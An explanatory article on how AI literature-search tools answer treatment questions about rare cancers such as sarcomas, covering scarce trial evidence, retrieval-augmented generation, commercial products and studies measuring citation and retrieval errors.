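# AI literature search and treatment advice for rare cancers: benefits, errors and oversight

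## Rare cancers and the evidence for treating them

AI literature-search tools answer clinical questions by finding medical publications and writing a cited summary or recommendation. Doctors have most reason to use them when they have little experience of a disease, as is common with rare cancers. For example, a general oncologist who mostly treats breast, bowel and lung cancer may have a patient with a sarcoma, a cancer of bone or of soft tissue such as muscle and fat. The sarcoma is of a subtype she sees once in several years, and it has spread. The patient has already had an anthracycline, the kind of chemotherapy doctors most often give for sarcoma, but the latest scan shows the tumour growing again. The oncologist enters the subtype, the patient's age and the treatment so far, and asks what to give next. The tool produces a paragraph recommending a drug, with four citations.

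How far she can rely on that paragraph depends on the research behind it, and for most rare cancers there is not much.

### What counts as rare

The definition of a rare cancer varies by region. In Europe, a cancer is rare if fewer than 6 in every 100,000 people develop it in a year, a threshold that comes from the RARECARE research project. The American threshold is fewer than 15, according to the *rare cancer* entry in the National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms. For comparison, the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2017* put breast cancer in women and prostate cancer in men at about 123 per 100,000 each.

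Whether a cancer counts as rare depends on the country as well as on the threshold. The US National Cancer Institute gives stomach cancer as an example of a rare cancer. In Europe, stomach tumours are common, with about 17 cases per 100,000 people a year, according to *Burden and centralised treatment in Europe of rare tumours* (Gatta, Capocaccia and colleagues, 2017), which used the records of 83 cancer registries.

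Gatta and colleagues listed 198 rare cancers, which together made up 24% of all cancers diagnosed in the European Union between 2000 and 2007. For the United States, ecancer's *One in 5 cancers diagnosed in the United States* gives about 20% of patients, using the European threshold. Patients with rare cancers also do worse. Five years after diagnosis, relative survival (survival compared with that of similar people in the general population) was 48.5% for rare cancers and 63.4% for common ones. The gap remained when Gatta and colleagues left out common cancers with a good outlook, such as breast and prostate. They attributed it to several factors, including tumour biology, late or wrong diagnosis, and a shortage of effective drugs and evidence-based guidelines.

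Sarcomas show how few patients a single type of cancer can have. Together they have an incidence of 5.86 per 100,000, just under the European threshold for a rare cancer. But Strönisch, Märdian and Flörcken (2023) note in *Centralized and Interdisciplinary Therapy Management in the Treatment of Sarcomas* that the World Health Organization's classification divides them into more than a hundred subtypes. Chordoma, which grows along the spine and at the base of the skull, is diagnosed in an estimated 371 people a year in the European Union. Genetic testing divides cancers further and can identify a rare disease within a common one. *Introducing the PLOS collection on rare cancer* gives the example of colon cancers that carry an NTRK fusion, an abnormal joining of two genes.

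### Why randomised trials are scarce

A randomised trial assigns patients to the new or old treatment by chance. The two groups then differ, on average, only in their treatment, so a difference in survival is hard to explain in any other way. These trials need many patients, which makes them difficult to run for rare cancers.

What counts in a survival trial is the number of deaths, and a standard formula gives the number needed, *D*, when the two groups are of equal size:

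*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln *HR*)²

*HR* is the hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in the other. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a drug that cuts the death rate by 30% (*HR* = 0.7), investigators need about 247 deaths. If every new chordoma patient in the European Union joined the trial, and roughly 37% of them died within five years, reaching that number would take nearly two years of enrolment and five more of follow-up. In practice only a fraction of patients join, and a trial of a second drug can enrol only patients whose first drug has failed. For a drug that halves the death rate, investigators need only about 65 deaths, so small trials can detect very good drugs but tend to miss moderately good ones.

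Investigators can gather enough patients by working across borders, but this adds organisational and regulatory work. *International clinical trials setting for rare cancers* discusses these demands from the perspective of the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer. Large comparative trials are a minority even for cancer in general. In a preprint, *Bridging Data Gaps in Oncology*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the cancer studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register. Of 73,142 trials with a stated phase, 10,309 (14%) were in phase III, when investigators usually compare a new treatment with the standard one.

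They aimed to suggest treatments for rare cancers by drawing on trials in other cancers, but they ran into the same shortage of evidence. They excluded every cancer with fewer than 20 different treatments on record. They acknowledge that they demonstrated the method on melanoma because there was too little evidence on rare cancers to check it against. Gatta and colleagues classify melanoma of the skin as a common cancer.

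### What there is instead

Doctors rank the types of evidence below the randomised trial roughly in this order. The ranking is a rule of thumb, because a careful study of a weaker type can be better evidence than a careless one of a stronger type.

In a single-arm trial, every patient gets the new drug, and the investigators decide in advance who may enter, what dose to give and when to scan. Such a trial can show how often tumours shrink, and because tumours seldom shrink by themselves, the drug probably caused the shrinkage. It cannot show that the drug helps patients live longer, because there is no comparison group. "No growth for six months" is especially hard to interpret in a sarcoma that grows slowly even without treatment.

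Trials that enrol patients by mutation, regardless of which organ the cancer started in, are often called basket trials. Most are also single-arm trials and have the same limits. They may be the only trials open to a patient with a very rare tumour, and they can show that a drug works against a particular genetic fault in several kinds of cancer. But a trial of sixty patients may include only two with the subtype in question, so the overall response rate mostly reflects how the other fifty-eight responded.

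A registry records all patients with a disease in a region, a country or a network of hospitals. It covers more patients than trials do, including the old and the frail, whom trials tend to exclude. It can show how common a cancer is and how long patients live. It is much weaker evidence of which treatment is better, because doctors choose different treatments for fitter patients. Registries also have gaps. Gatta and colleagues discarded 17% of the cases in their study of hospitals because nobody had recorded where the patient was treated, and they asked registries to start routinely collecting basic information on tumour stage.

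For a retrospective series, researchers review the records of patients whose treatment is already under way or over. *Treatment Patterns and Survival among Adult Patients with Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma* (Nagar, Mytelka and colleagues, 2018) is a large series that draws on the records of 807 patients, extracted by 130 physicians in four countries. Some of its authors worked for the drug company Eli Lilly. A much smaller series on clear-cell sarcoma, by Ipach and colleagues (2011), had 11 patients and is included in the review by Strönisch and colleagues. A series can describe what doctors gave and what followed, often in more detail than a registry, but comparisons between groups within it can easily mislead. *Survival Outcomes of Ewing Sarcoma and Rhabdomyosarcoma* (Yeo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared large and small Canadian centres, but the patients were on average 32 years old at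 the large centres and 41 at the small ones, a difference that could affect survival by itself.

Case reports, which are published accounts of one patient or a few, can show that a response is possible but not how likely it is, because doctors write up patients who recovered and seldom those who did not. Laboratory findings are the weakest evidence. If a drug kills tumour cells in a dish or shrinks a tumour in a mouse, that is a reason to run a trial, but many such drugs turn out not to help patients.

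### Guidelines, tumour boards and reference centres

Few doctors have time to weigh all this for each patient, so expert bodies issue guidelines, which are sets of treatment recommendations revised in dated versions. The European Society for Medical Oncology publishes one for sarcoma, and Germany has its own, known as the S3 guideline. For a sarcoma that has not spread, guidelines specify an MRI scan of the tumour, a CT scan to look for spread, a biopsy by a particular technique, and then removal of the tumour in one piece with a margin of healthy tissue. They are less specific once the sarcoma has spread. Treatment is then based on drugs, and Strönisch and colleagues call whether to operate on metastases an individual decision. For some rare cancers, the evidence does not support a uniform standard.

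When the guideline is vague, specialists from several disciplines meet as a tumour board to agree on a recommendation for one patient. To certify a sarcoma centre, the German Cancer Society requires a board with specialists in radiology, pathology, surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment. Boards are fallible. *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 sarcoma centres reached only 33.3% agreement on shared test cases.

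The most experienced boards sit in reference centres, hospitals that treat many patients with a given rare cancer and advise other hospitals. In France, a network of 26 such centres, NETSARC, has covered sarcoma since 2010. Pathologists elsewhere must send every suspected sarcoma to the network for a second look, according to *Nationwide incidence of sarcomas and connective tissue tumors of intermediate malignancy*. This check is important because even a well-run literature search is useless if it covers the wrong subtype. The French centres also discuss patients from other hospitals remotely, so patients do not always have to travel. *No Geographical Inequalities in Survival for Sarcoma Patients in France* found no association between survival and distance from a centre.

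### Survival at specialised centres

Most studies find that sarcoma patients live longer when a specialised centre treats them. The largest analysis, *Surgery in reference centers improves survival of sarcoma patients* (Blay, Honore and colleagues, 2019), followed 29,497 newly diagnosed French patients, about a third of whom had their operation at a reference centre. After adjustment for factors such as age and the size, depth and grade of the tumour, the death rate was about a third lower among patients operated on at these centres (hazard ratio 0.681, 95% confidence interval 0.618 to 0.749). The findings in a review by Strönisch and colleagues mostly agree. The review includes a study of 9,205 patients by Venigalla and colleagues (2018), in which 72.2% of patients at expert centres were alive after five years, compared with 57.1% elsewhere.

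None of these studies was randomised, and the patients who reach a specialist centre differ from those who do not, which can make specialist care look better or worse than it is. An English study of 260 patients, summarised in a conference abstract in *Oral Presentations*, found identical overall survival at the specialist centre and at general hospitals. But the centre had treated bigger and more aggressive tumours, and when the researchers compared similar tumours, survival there was 1.6 times better. The full paper, *Should Soft Tissue Sarcomas be Treated at a Specialist Centre?* (Bhangu, Beard and Grimer, 2004), reported that the tumour grew back in the same place in 19% of the centre's patients and 39% of the others. In American data, the bias favours distant centres. *Greater travel distance to specialized facilities is associated with higher survival* (Fujiwara, Ogura and Healey, 2021)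 found that patients whose cancer had already spread stayed closer to home, which makes results at distant centres look better unless researchers correct for it.

The case for expert centres is still convincing for surgery, largely because it is clear how they help. Their surgeons more often remove the whole tumour with clean edges. In a study of 2,945 patients with sarcoma at the back of the abdomen, which Strönisch and colleagues include, the rates of such removal were 41.9% at expert centres and 12.5% elsewhere.

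The evidence for tumour boards is more mixed. In the French data, patients whose cases went before a board but who then had surgery outside a reference centre had worse overall survival. Strönisch and colleagues also found two studies in which discussion at a board was associated with shorter survival. This may be because doctors bring the patients they are most worried about to a board.

Surgery will no longer decide the outcome for the oncologist's patient, and the evidence at this stage is much weaker. In a later analysis of 43,975 French patients, *Improved nationwide survival of sarcoma patients with a network of reference centers*, Blay, Penel and colleagues found that survival rose across three successive periods between 2010 and 2020, including among patients with metastases. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and better drugs and scans may account for some of the improvement.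 The result gives the oncologist a reason to call a reference centre, but it doesn't measure how much that would help.

### Language models, and three questions about an answer

The tool on her screen relies on a large language model, an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and writes its answers word by word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of existing text, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. To answer a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, adds one, and repeats. The model itself has no stored articles to consult. A finding repeated in thousands of texts changes its internal numbers a lot, while a report on 11 patients may barely change them. Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing published was in its training text. A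 model with a January cutoff has learned nothing from a trial published in March, even if a doctor consults it in October. Literature-search tools partly get around this with retrieval, a search step that passes documents to the model along with the question.

Three things then have to be true of the answer, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The four cited papers must be real and must include patients with this disease, not just cells in a dish. A model can write as fluently about a single case report as about a randomised trial, so fluent prose doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

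The evidence has to be current. Evidence is outdated if a later trial, guideline, approval, withdrawal or retraction has overturned or replaced it. The text of an old paper doesn't change when a bigger trial contradicts it, so the oncologist can find out only by looking for later evidence.

The evidence also has to fit the patient. Evidence is misapplied when it is sound and up to date but comes from people who differ from her patient in a way that matters, such as having another subtype, no earlier chemotherapy or a healthier heart. To check this, she needs to compare the trial's entry rules with the patient's record, and she has typed only three facts from that record into the tool.

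## How AI literature-search tools produce an answer

Two AI tools can give an oncologist similar paragraphs, each with four citations, but produce them differently. One may write the paragraph from its training alone and then add references, while the other may search millions of documents before writing. The two methods are prone to different errors, and the oncologist can rarely tell from the screen which one a tool has used.

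### Four designs

The simplest design is a language model that answers using only what it learned in training. It generates references word by word, like the rest of its text, so it can cite a paper that doesn't exist, with a plausible title and the name of a real journal. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, could not trace 13.3% of the references that GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, generated this way, or 77.2% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

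A tool of the second design searches an index, which is a stored collection of documents, and the model then writes its answer from the best matches. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Because of the search, the tool's references mostly point to real documents. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence, an American literature-search tool for clinicians, returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. The model can also still write from memory, so an answer can mix remembered and retrieved material with no visible difference between them.

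An agent is a language model that chooses each step, such as another search, based on the result of the last one. Given the oncologist's question, an agent might search for the subtype by its current name, find an older name in one of the papers, search for that too, and then look for a guideline. This takes longer, and an early mistake can misdirect every later search.

The last design is a curated database with a language interface. Editors write and update the medical content, and the software searches only that content. This keeps out bad sources, but the answer can be no better than what the editors have covered, and a very rare sarcoma may have only a paragraph in a general chapter on sarcoma. In some products the model writes a new answer from the editors' text. Others return passages verbatim, as does the AI search in UpToDate, a clinical reference work that many hospitals buy. Returning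 passages verbatim avoids errors in rewording, but the search can still pick the wrong passage.

### Where current products fit

OpenEvidence searches the literature before it writes an answer, and it later added agents and curated material. OpenEvidence (2025) announced the wide release of its first agent, DeepConsult, in July 2025. By then, it had content agreements with *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

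For cancer, the guidelines OpenEvidence has licensed probably matter more. It started with the treatment algorithms of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. These are flowcharts that lead from the stage, test results and earlier treatment to a set of options. When a doctor asks a question, the tool shows the most relevant algorithm next to the journal evidence, with a link to the NCCN's website. The NCCN put the content through its own quality check. When OpenEvidence later added the guidelines and flowcharts of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, its chief medical officer, Travis Zack, said that clinicians read decision trees naturally but that they are a challenge for language models. One likely reason is that copying a flowchart out as plain text removes the arrows that show which patients a drug is for.

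In September 2026 the company added OncoKB, a database that specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York maintain. For a genetic alteration in a given type of cancer, it lists the effect on the tumour, the associated therapies and the level of evidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. That could be very useful for a rare cancer, because looking up an entry avoids a search through similar papers. OncoKB helps the oncologist only if a laboratory has found an alteration it covers in her patient's tumour.

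OpenEvidence launched four new models the same month, which differ mainly in how long they search. Osler, the default, answers in under five seconds, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Sackett takes around 30 seconds, runs more rounds of searching and is more likely to ask the doctor for clarification. Snow takes five minutes and writes a report, and the company intends it for complex cases and questions on which the evidence is unsettled. Those would include a rare sarcoma that has stopped responding to treatment, but a doctor who types her question without choosing a model gets Osler. Darwin is a research preview for institutions, including the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD).

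In *National Organization for Rare Disorders and OpenEvidence Partner* (2026), NORD announced that it is also working with the company on a library of rare-disease summaries. AI drafts the summaries from the literature and specialists review them, which makes this part of the tool more like a curated database.

OpenEvidence discloses much less about how it works. In September 2025 the company's website named its journal partners, engineers and investors but not its language models, the size of its index or its search method. The NCCN announcement refers only to "secure, proprietary systems". In another announcement, OpenEvidence claims to use data from "hundreds of thousands of journals", ranked in real time by evidence and quality. That number is hard to believe, since MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, indexes only about 5,000. The company doesn't explain how the ranking works.

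UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, is the clearest example of a curated database with a language interface. It "draws only from UpToDate content", according to Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI*, and Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports that it has no access to the wider web. About 7,600 contributors produced the content (Southwick, 2025). Wolters Kluwer (2025) promises that answers will show the contributors' clinical reasoning and link to the source text, so a doctor can check an answer against a page that a named expert wrote. She can't see which passages the software ruled out, or how it determines that UpToDate has no answer to her question.

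General AI laboratories also make products for clinicians. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to verified clinicians in the United States, combines a quick search with an agent called deep research that writes longer cited reports. According to OpenAI's page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the software chooses sources based on the prompt, including peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and public health guidance, but the page doesn't list them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*, that the company trains the models on leading journals in PubMed and restricts web search to trusted sites such as the Food and Drug Administration's. Training and search can both shape an answer, but the model can consult an article's text only if its search finds the article. It is unclear from this account how much of the journal literature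 the search can reach.

Anthropic has taken another approach and connected its general model, Claude, to outside databases. Its PubMed connector for healthcare organisations gives Claude access to more than 35 million items, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. PubMed is public, so a doctor knows what the index contains, but she still doesn't know what search terms Claude will use or how many results it will read. PubMed holds abstracts and links to the full papers elsewhere.

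Some hospitals now connect these tools to their patient records so that answers can take account of the individual patient. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, has done this with OpenEvidence (Cedars-Sinai, 2026). OneOncology, a network of American cancer practices, plans to link OpenEvidence to tumour genetics and trial-matching systems, according to AJMC's *OneOncology Partners With OpenEvidence to Give Physicians Access Within Clinical Workflows* (2026). Such a link would give the tool more information than the three facts the oncologist typed, but whether that improves the search depends on how the software uses the extra text.

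### Retrieval, step by step

Suppose the patient has clear-cell sarcoma, a rare cancer that usually starts near a tendon. The companies don't publish their pipelines, but most retrieval systems work roughly as follows.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages of a few sentences or paragraphs. Kim and colleagues' index included StatPearls, a medical teaching collection whose 9,300 articles became 301,200 passages, about 32 per article. Splitting lets a search find the relevant paragraph in a long review, but it separates text from its context. A table row such as "clear-cell sarcoma, 2, 1" can't be understood without the column headings, and a paragraph on response rates may leave out which patients were in the trial.

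A second AI model, called an embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its training has adjusted it so that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. Kim and colleagues used one called MedCPT, whose developers trained it on records of searches in PubMed. When the oncologist enters her question, the software turns that into a vector as well, and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

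cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) ÷ (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector, *d* is the passage's vector, *n* is the number of entries in each, and |*q*| is the length of *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each vector has two entries, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0 for the same question.

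The score measures how similar two texts are in subject and wording. It does not measure whether the passage is true, how old it is or how many patients it covers. For example, "The drug shrank clear-cell sarcomas" and "the drug did not shrink clear-cell sarcomas" tend to get similar vectors because they share a subject and use nearly the same words, so a search for either will probably find both.

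Comparing vectors is fast enough to search millions of passages but crude, so many systems add a reranking step. A reranker is a slower model that takes the question and one passage together and scores how well the passage answers the question. It scores only the hundred or so best matches. Developers can also make it favour recent papers, guidelines or large trials. This is sensible for breast cancer, but for clear-cell sarcoma it could rank the only relevant evidence, a series of 11 patients, below a large trial in other sarcomas. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* raises a related concern that OpenEvidence's hierarchy of evidence could devalue studies of patients in ordinary care.

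The software puts the top *k* passages (the developers choose *k*) into the language model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them by number. The model writes an answer, and the software turns each citation number into a link. A citation shows which passage the model attached to a sentence, but the model may have written the sentence from its training data and attached the closest passage afterwards.

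### Measuring a search

Two figures describe how good the top *k* are:

precision at *k* = relevant passages among the top *k* ÷ *k*

recall at *k* = relevant papers with a passage in the top *k* ÷ all relevant papers

Suppose four relevant papers exist on treating clear-cell sarcoma after an anthracycline. The tool returns sixteen passages, and two of them come from relevant papers, each from a different one. Precision at 16 is 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5%, and recall at 16 is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. If both passages had come from the same paper, precision would still be 12.5%, but recall would fall to 25%.

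Raising *k* usually improves recall and lowers precision. If the tool returned 32 passages and found one more relevant paper, recall would rise to 75%, but 29 of the 32 passages would be irrelevant. In rare diseases, precision is low even when the search is perfect. With four relevant papers and one useful passage in each, it can't exceed 25% at *k* = 16. Recall matters more to the oncologist because a missing paper may contradict the answer. She can judge precision by reading the passages the tool found, but she can't work out recall without knowing how many relevant papers exist, and the tool can't tell her that.

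### What 18 experts found

Most studies of medical retrieval score only the final answer. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each step, so theirs is the most useful study of where retrieval goes wrong. They used 200 questions, half sent by patients to an online consultation service and half written in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. The system retrieved the top 16 passages (*k* = 16) from an index that combined PubMed, StatPearls, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks and a collection of guidelines. The experts made 80,502 judgements in total.

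The search itself did badly. Only 22% of the sixteen passages were relevant, even though the experts counted a passage as relevant if it partly supported a single point that a correct answer needed. The sixteen passages together covered 33% of those points, and for 31% of the questions, no passage was relevant. For the exam-style questions, which are full of medical history and symptoms, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for the patients' short questions. This is a reason for some caution about tools that add the patient's record to the search, because the extra detail can make the right paper harder to find, even if it may help the model judge whether a treatment fits.

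GPT-4o then cited only 49% of the relevant passages the search had found, and Llama only 28%. GPT-4o gave an average of 4.9 references per question, of which 1.8 were to relevant passages and 2.6 to irrelevant ones, so a doctor who clicked on a citation would have been more likely to reach an unhelpful paper than a helpful one.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of answers free of factual errors fell by six percentage points for GPT-4o, from 68%, and by one point for Llama, from 39.5%. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than two points for both models, and the answers also became a little less complete. Experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error, so the small differences don't mean much. The researchers had expected retrieval to help, but these figures show no sign that it did.

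Retrieving a real document can make an answer wrong. GPT-4o on its own correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it took an upper limit of 25 from a passage about a different situation and called the level abnormal. When Llama was asked whether poison ivy is contagious, it was given passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and described her. A purely medical index would prevent the second error, but the first could happen with any index. For the oncologist, a similar error would be a dose or response rate taken from the wrong group of patients, with a genuine citation attached.

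Kim and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a filter, a model that screens each passage for relevance before it reaches the writing model. The other was query rewriting, in which the model first answers the question without retrieval and that answer becomes the search query. Neither helped consistently alone, but together they raised Llama's score over the model without retrieval by as much as 12 percentage points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and by 8.2 on the very hard MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same tests but nothing on three easier ones, where it already scored between 86% and 93%. Replacing MedCPT with other search models made no consistent difference.

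Both remedies carry risks for rare cancers that exam questions would not reveal. Even after training on the experts' judgements, the filter discarded about a third of the relevant passages. That does little harm when hundreds of papers report the same thing, but when there are only four, it could remove the one that matters. Rewriting bases the search on the model's first answer, so if that answer names the wrong drug, the search will look for papers about that drug and may well find some.

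It is uncertain how far the results apply to current products. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, the questions were about medicine in general, and the tools on sale in late 2026 use newer models and often search in several rounds. The study also tested retrieval where it has least to add, on questions that GPT-4o could largely answer without it. Models have had much less training text on clear-cell sarcoma, so a good search should help more there. The gain on MedXpertQA is consistent with this. The finding most likely to apply to current products is that a search can fail without any sign of it in the answer.

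### When there is nothing to find

A top-*k* search ranks passages against each other but doesn't check whether even the best one is relevant, so it returns sixteen passages whether there are four relevant papers or none. If the index contains nothing on treating clear-cell sarcoma after an anthracycline, the closest passages will be about other sarcomas, or about clear-cell sarcoma before any treatment. The model receives these passages with an instruction to write an answer, and it usually writes one even though they don't address the question.

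Developers can make a tool abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or states that it found no adequate evidence. The crudest way is to set a minimum similarity score and discard every passage below it. This works poorly by itself because a passage on the wrong sarcoma can score higher than an unusually worded passage on the right one. A filter like Kim and colleagues' is better suited to this. If no passage gets through, the software can stop without answering. Developers can also instruct the model to state when the passages don't contain the answer, or have a second model compare each finished recommendation with its source and withhold any that the source doesn't support.

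Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, added a check of the last kind to an experimental system for brain tumours. A component they call a safety governor releases each recommendation, qualifies it, defers it to a human or blocks it. When they deleted a decisive finding from the case notes, the system deferred 84.2% of the time, but 5.8% of its recommendations were still harmful. They report that in the ordinary cases the governor cut harmful recommendations from 11.7% to 3.9% but raised needless deferrals by 4.3 percentage points.

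These figures are weak evidence. The test cases came from public data and from vignettes written for the test, and the preprint gives two harm rates for what appears to be the same system without the governor, 11.7% in one table and 6.8% in another. With the second figure, the governor's benefit shrinks from 7.8 percentage points to 2.9. Still, any tool that can abstain faces this trade-off, because a stricter check stops more bad answers and also more good ones.

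The threshold for answering is especially hard to set in rare cancers. A tool that required a randomised trial would hardly ever give an answer, and a series of 11 patients may be well worth an oncologist's time. The tool would be more helpful if it presented the series, stated its size plainly and noted that the search found nothing stronger. It also has to distinguish "the search found nothing" from "nothing exists", because a search can miss a paper that is not in the index or fail because the search words were poorly chosen. Reports on the September 2026 OpenEvidence models give their answer times but not how often they decline to answer.

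### Why rare cancers are hard to search for

Kim and colleagues' questions did not focus on cancer, so their study can't show how much worse retrieval is for a sarcoma. There are good reasons to expect it to be worse.

Names are the most obvious problem, because pathologists rename tumours as they learn more about them. Clear-cell sarcoma used to be called "malignant melanoma of soft parts", and a search for the current name can miss papers that use only the old one. Worse, passages about clear-cell sarcoma of the kidney, an unrelated childhood tumour, will get high similarity scores because the names overlap. A doctor might not notice that a response rate in the answer came from the wrong disease.

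Sometimes the definition of a disease changes along with its name. Before the late 1990s, pathologists classed many tumours of the stomach wall as leiomyosarcoma, a cancer of smooth muscle. They would now call these gastrointestinal stromal tumours, which respond to different drugs. A list of synonyms cannot fix this, because the old papers group patients with both diseases under one name. Abbreviations and spelling variants are easier to handle, because a developer can add them from a medical dictionary and an agent may pick them up between searches.

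Without a licence, a tool may have only the abstract of a paper. The abstract usually contains the main result for a common cancer, but the useful detail for a rare one is often in the full text. In the trial of sixty patients that included two with the right subtype, the abstract gives the response rate for all sixty, and the two patients appear in a table behind the paywall. OpenEvidence's agreements with two leading general journals don't by themselves give it access to the specialist journals that publish most small sarcoma series. Open Pharma asks how anyone can be confident that the tool's summaries represent all the evidence if it can't access every journal.

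Language narrows the search further. A hospital may have published the largest case series on a subtype in Japanese or French, and Germany publishes its S3 sarcoma guideline in German. PubMed has English abstracts for many foreign-language papers but not all. Some embedding models can match an English question to a German passage, but only if the developers included the German document in the index.

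Finally, many results in rare cancers appear first, and sometimes only, as conference abstracts. A team that has treated nine patients may present the results at a sarcoma meeting and never write a full paper. PubMed leaves out most meeting abstracts, so a tool that relies on it will miss them unless its developers add conference collections separately. Once indexed, an abstract can match a question better than a longer, more careful paper published two years later with a different result, because a 300-word abstract fits into a single passage and states its result in the first few lines.

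## What doctors and patients stand to gain

An oncologist who sees a sarcoma subtype once in several years may have no time for a thorough literature search, so even an AI search that misses papers can be better than none. But the tool's recommendation can help her patient only if there is useful evidence she would otherwise miss, and the tool finds it and reports it correctly. She must then make a better decision than she would have made alone, and that decision must help the patient live longer, suffer fewer side effects or get the right treatment sooner.

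Researchers have tested these four premises very unevenly. They have plenty of data on how often doctors use the tools but very little on what happens to their patients.

### What doctors are looking for

Doctors want this kind of help. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 American clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* *JAMA* published the study on 15 October 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the study period. By 2026, about 90% of one month's users came back the next month, up from about 70% in early 2024.

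Oncologists and haematologists used the AI tool most, and queries about particular studies and trials were more common in their specialties than in any other. Across all physicians, 33.1% of queries were about treatment and management, compared with 13.9% about diagnosis. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a language model sorted the queries by purpose and topic, so these percentages depend partly on how accurately it sorted them.

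Many doctors also asked about matters outside their specialty. The share of such queries ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency doctors, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). The oncologists' figure may understate how often they ask about unfamiliar cancers. If a doctor who mostly treats breast cancer asks about clear-cell sarcoma, the question presumably counts as oncology, even if she has never treated the disease.

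OpenEvidence did not fund the study, but it supplied the data, with identifying details removed, and three co-authors work for the company. A French-language article for Swiss doctors, *OpenEvidence* (2026), notes that the JAMA Network also licenses content to the company. These ties matter little for a count of users and queries, but would matter more for a claim that the answers were right, which the researchers did not test. Doctors may keep using a tool simply because it is free and fast.

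Heavy use suggests that doctors often feel short of information, but it doesn't show that the literature contains what they need. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does, from informal interviews with 10 physicians at American institutions. When a patient fell outside the guidelines, doctors in oncology, surgery and internal medicine often turned to case reports, as well as to colleagues and specialist networks.

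AI literature search can probably help some patients with rare cancers by finding evidence their oncologist would have missed. This is most likely when a drug works well against a particular genetic fault and the reports on it are scattered across journals that a general oncologist never reads. For many subtypes, though, nobody has done the research, and even a perfect search would only confirm how little evidence there is. That still has some value, because the oncologist can stop looking and call a reference centre.

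### Finding the one report that matters

Lee and colleagues held their interviews while building OGCaReBench, a set of 639 questions that tests whether a model can find and use evidence about rare cases. They started with 53,617 open-access case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers. To keep the cases rare, they excluded reports from 2022 or earlier and any report cited by more than three articles, or by more than one article that wasn't a case report. They drew 1,500 at random from the 28,219 that remained.

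Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to turn these reports into questions. Each question gives the patient's history up to the key decision, lists the standard options that are ruled out, and asks what to do next. The correct answer is what the doctors in the report did. The team then used another model, Claude 4 Opus, to change details such as age and wording and add unrelated illnesses, so that the question no longer read like the report. Eight physicians rated the questions and answers, and the team kept only those rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

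One question describes a woman in her seventies with liver disease who is bleeding dangerously from swollen veins around the anus. A clot in the main vein to the liver and fluid in the abdomen rule out the usual procedures. The right answer is to pass a needle directly into the bleeding vein through an opening at the back of the pelvis. Doctors are unlikely to know this unless they have read about a similar case.

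Nine models answered the questions, first from memory and then with one, three or five case reports retrieved by a search. Finally, the researchers gave each model the right report. The table shows results for four of the models, using the search method that worked best overall.

| Correct answers (%), Lee and colleagues | From memory | 1 report | 3 reports | 5 reports | Right report supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
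| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 84.4 |
| MedGemma (medical model) | 37.1 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 78.7 |
| OpenBioLLM (medical model) | 37.6 | 63.1 | 47.6 | not tested | 76.1 |

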